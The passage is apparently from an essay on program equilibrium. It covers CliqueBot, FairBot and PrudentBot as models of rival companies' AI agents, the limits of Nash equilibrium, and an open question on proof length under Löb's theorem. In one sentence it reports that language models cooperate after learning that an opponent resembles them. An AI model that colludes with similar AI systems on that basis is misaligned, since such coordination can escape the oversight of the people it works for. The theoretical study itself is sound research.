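Neither CliqueBot nor FairBot is a good model of agents from rival companies. CliqueBot might describe copies of one company's agent reasonably well if each could verify that the other was running the same code with the same instructions. PrudentBot needs even more information than FairBot, because it also checks how its opponent would act against DefectBot. For a language-model agent, that would mean predicting its behaviour in a situation that may never occur.

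Nash equilibrium is much older and more widely used than the other ideas in the table, but its results are mixed too. Limits on the players' memory can change which outcomes are equilibria, and in large games finding an equilibrium may take too long for any player. Its predictions are safest when each player has a dominant action, because then no player has to predict what the others will do. Even then they can fail, as when language models cooperate after learning that their opponent is very similar to them, even though this doesn't change the payoffs.

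Further mathematics could make some of these answers more exact. Levine lists as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of p might need when Löb's theorem is applied to a k-symbol proof of □p → p. A bound with explicit constants would show what proof length is enough for cooperation, rather than only that some length is enough. As a first step, Levine proposes running a bounded proof search for two specific programs in a weak proof system and recording the smallest limit on proof length at which they cooperate. One could then repeat this with longer programs. If the required limit grew only polynomially with program length, FairBot's result would extend to complicated players without an enormous increase in proof length, although finding the proofs could still be slow. If it grew exponentially, the result would be practical only for very short programs.
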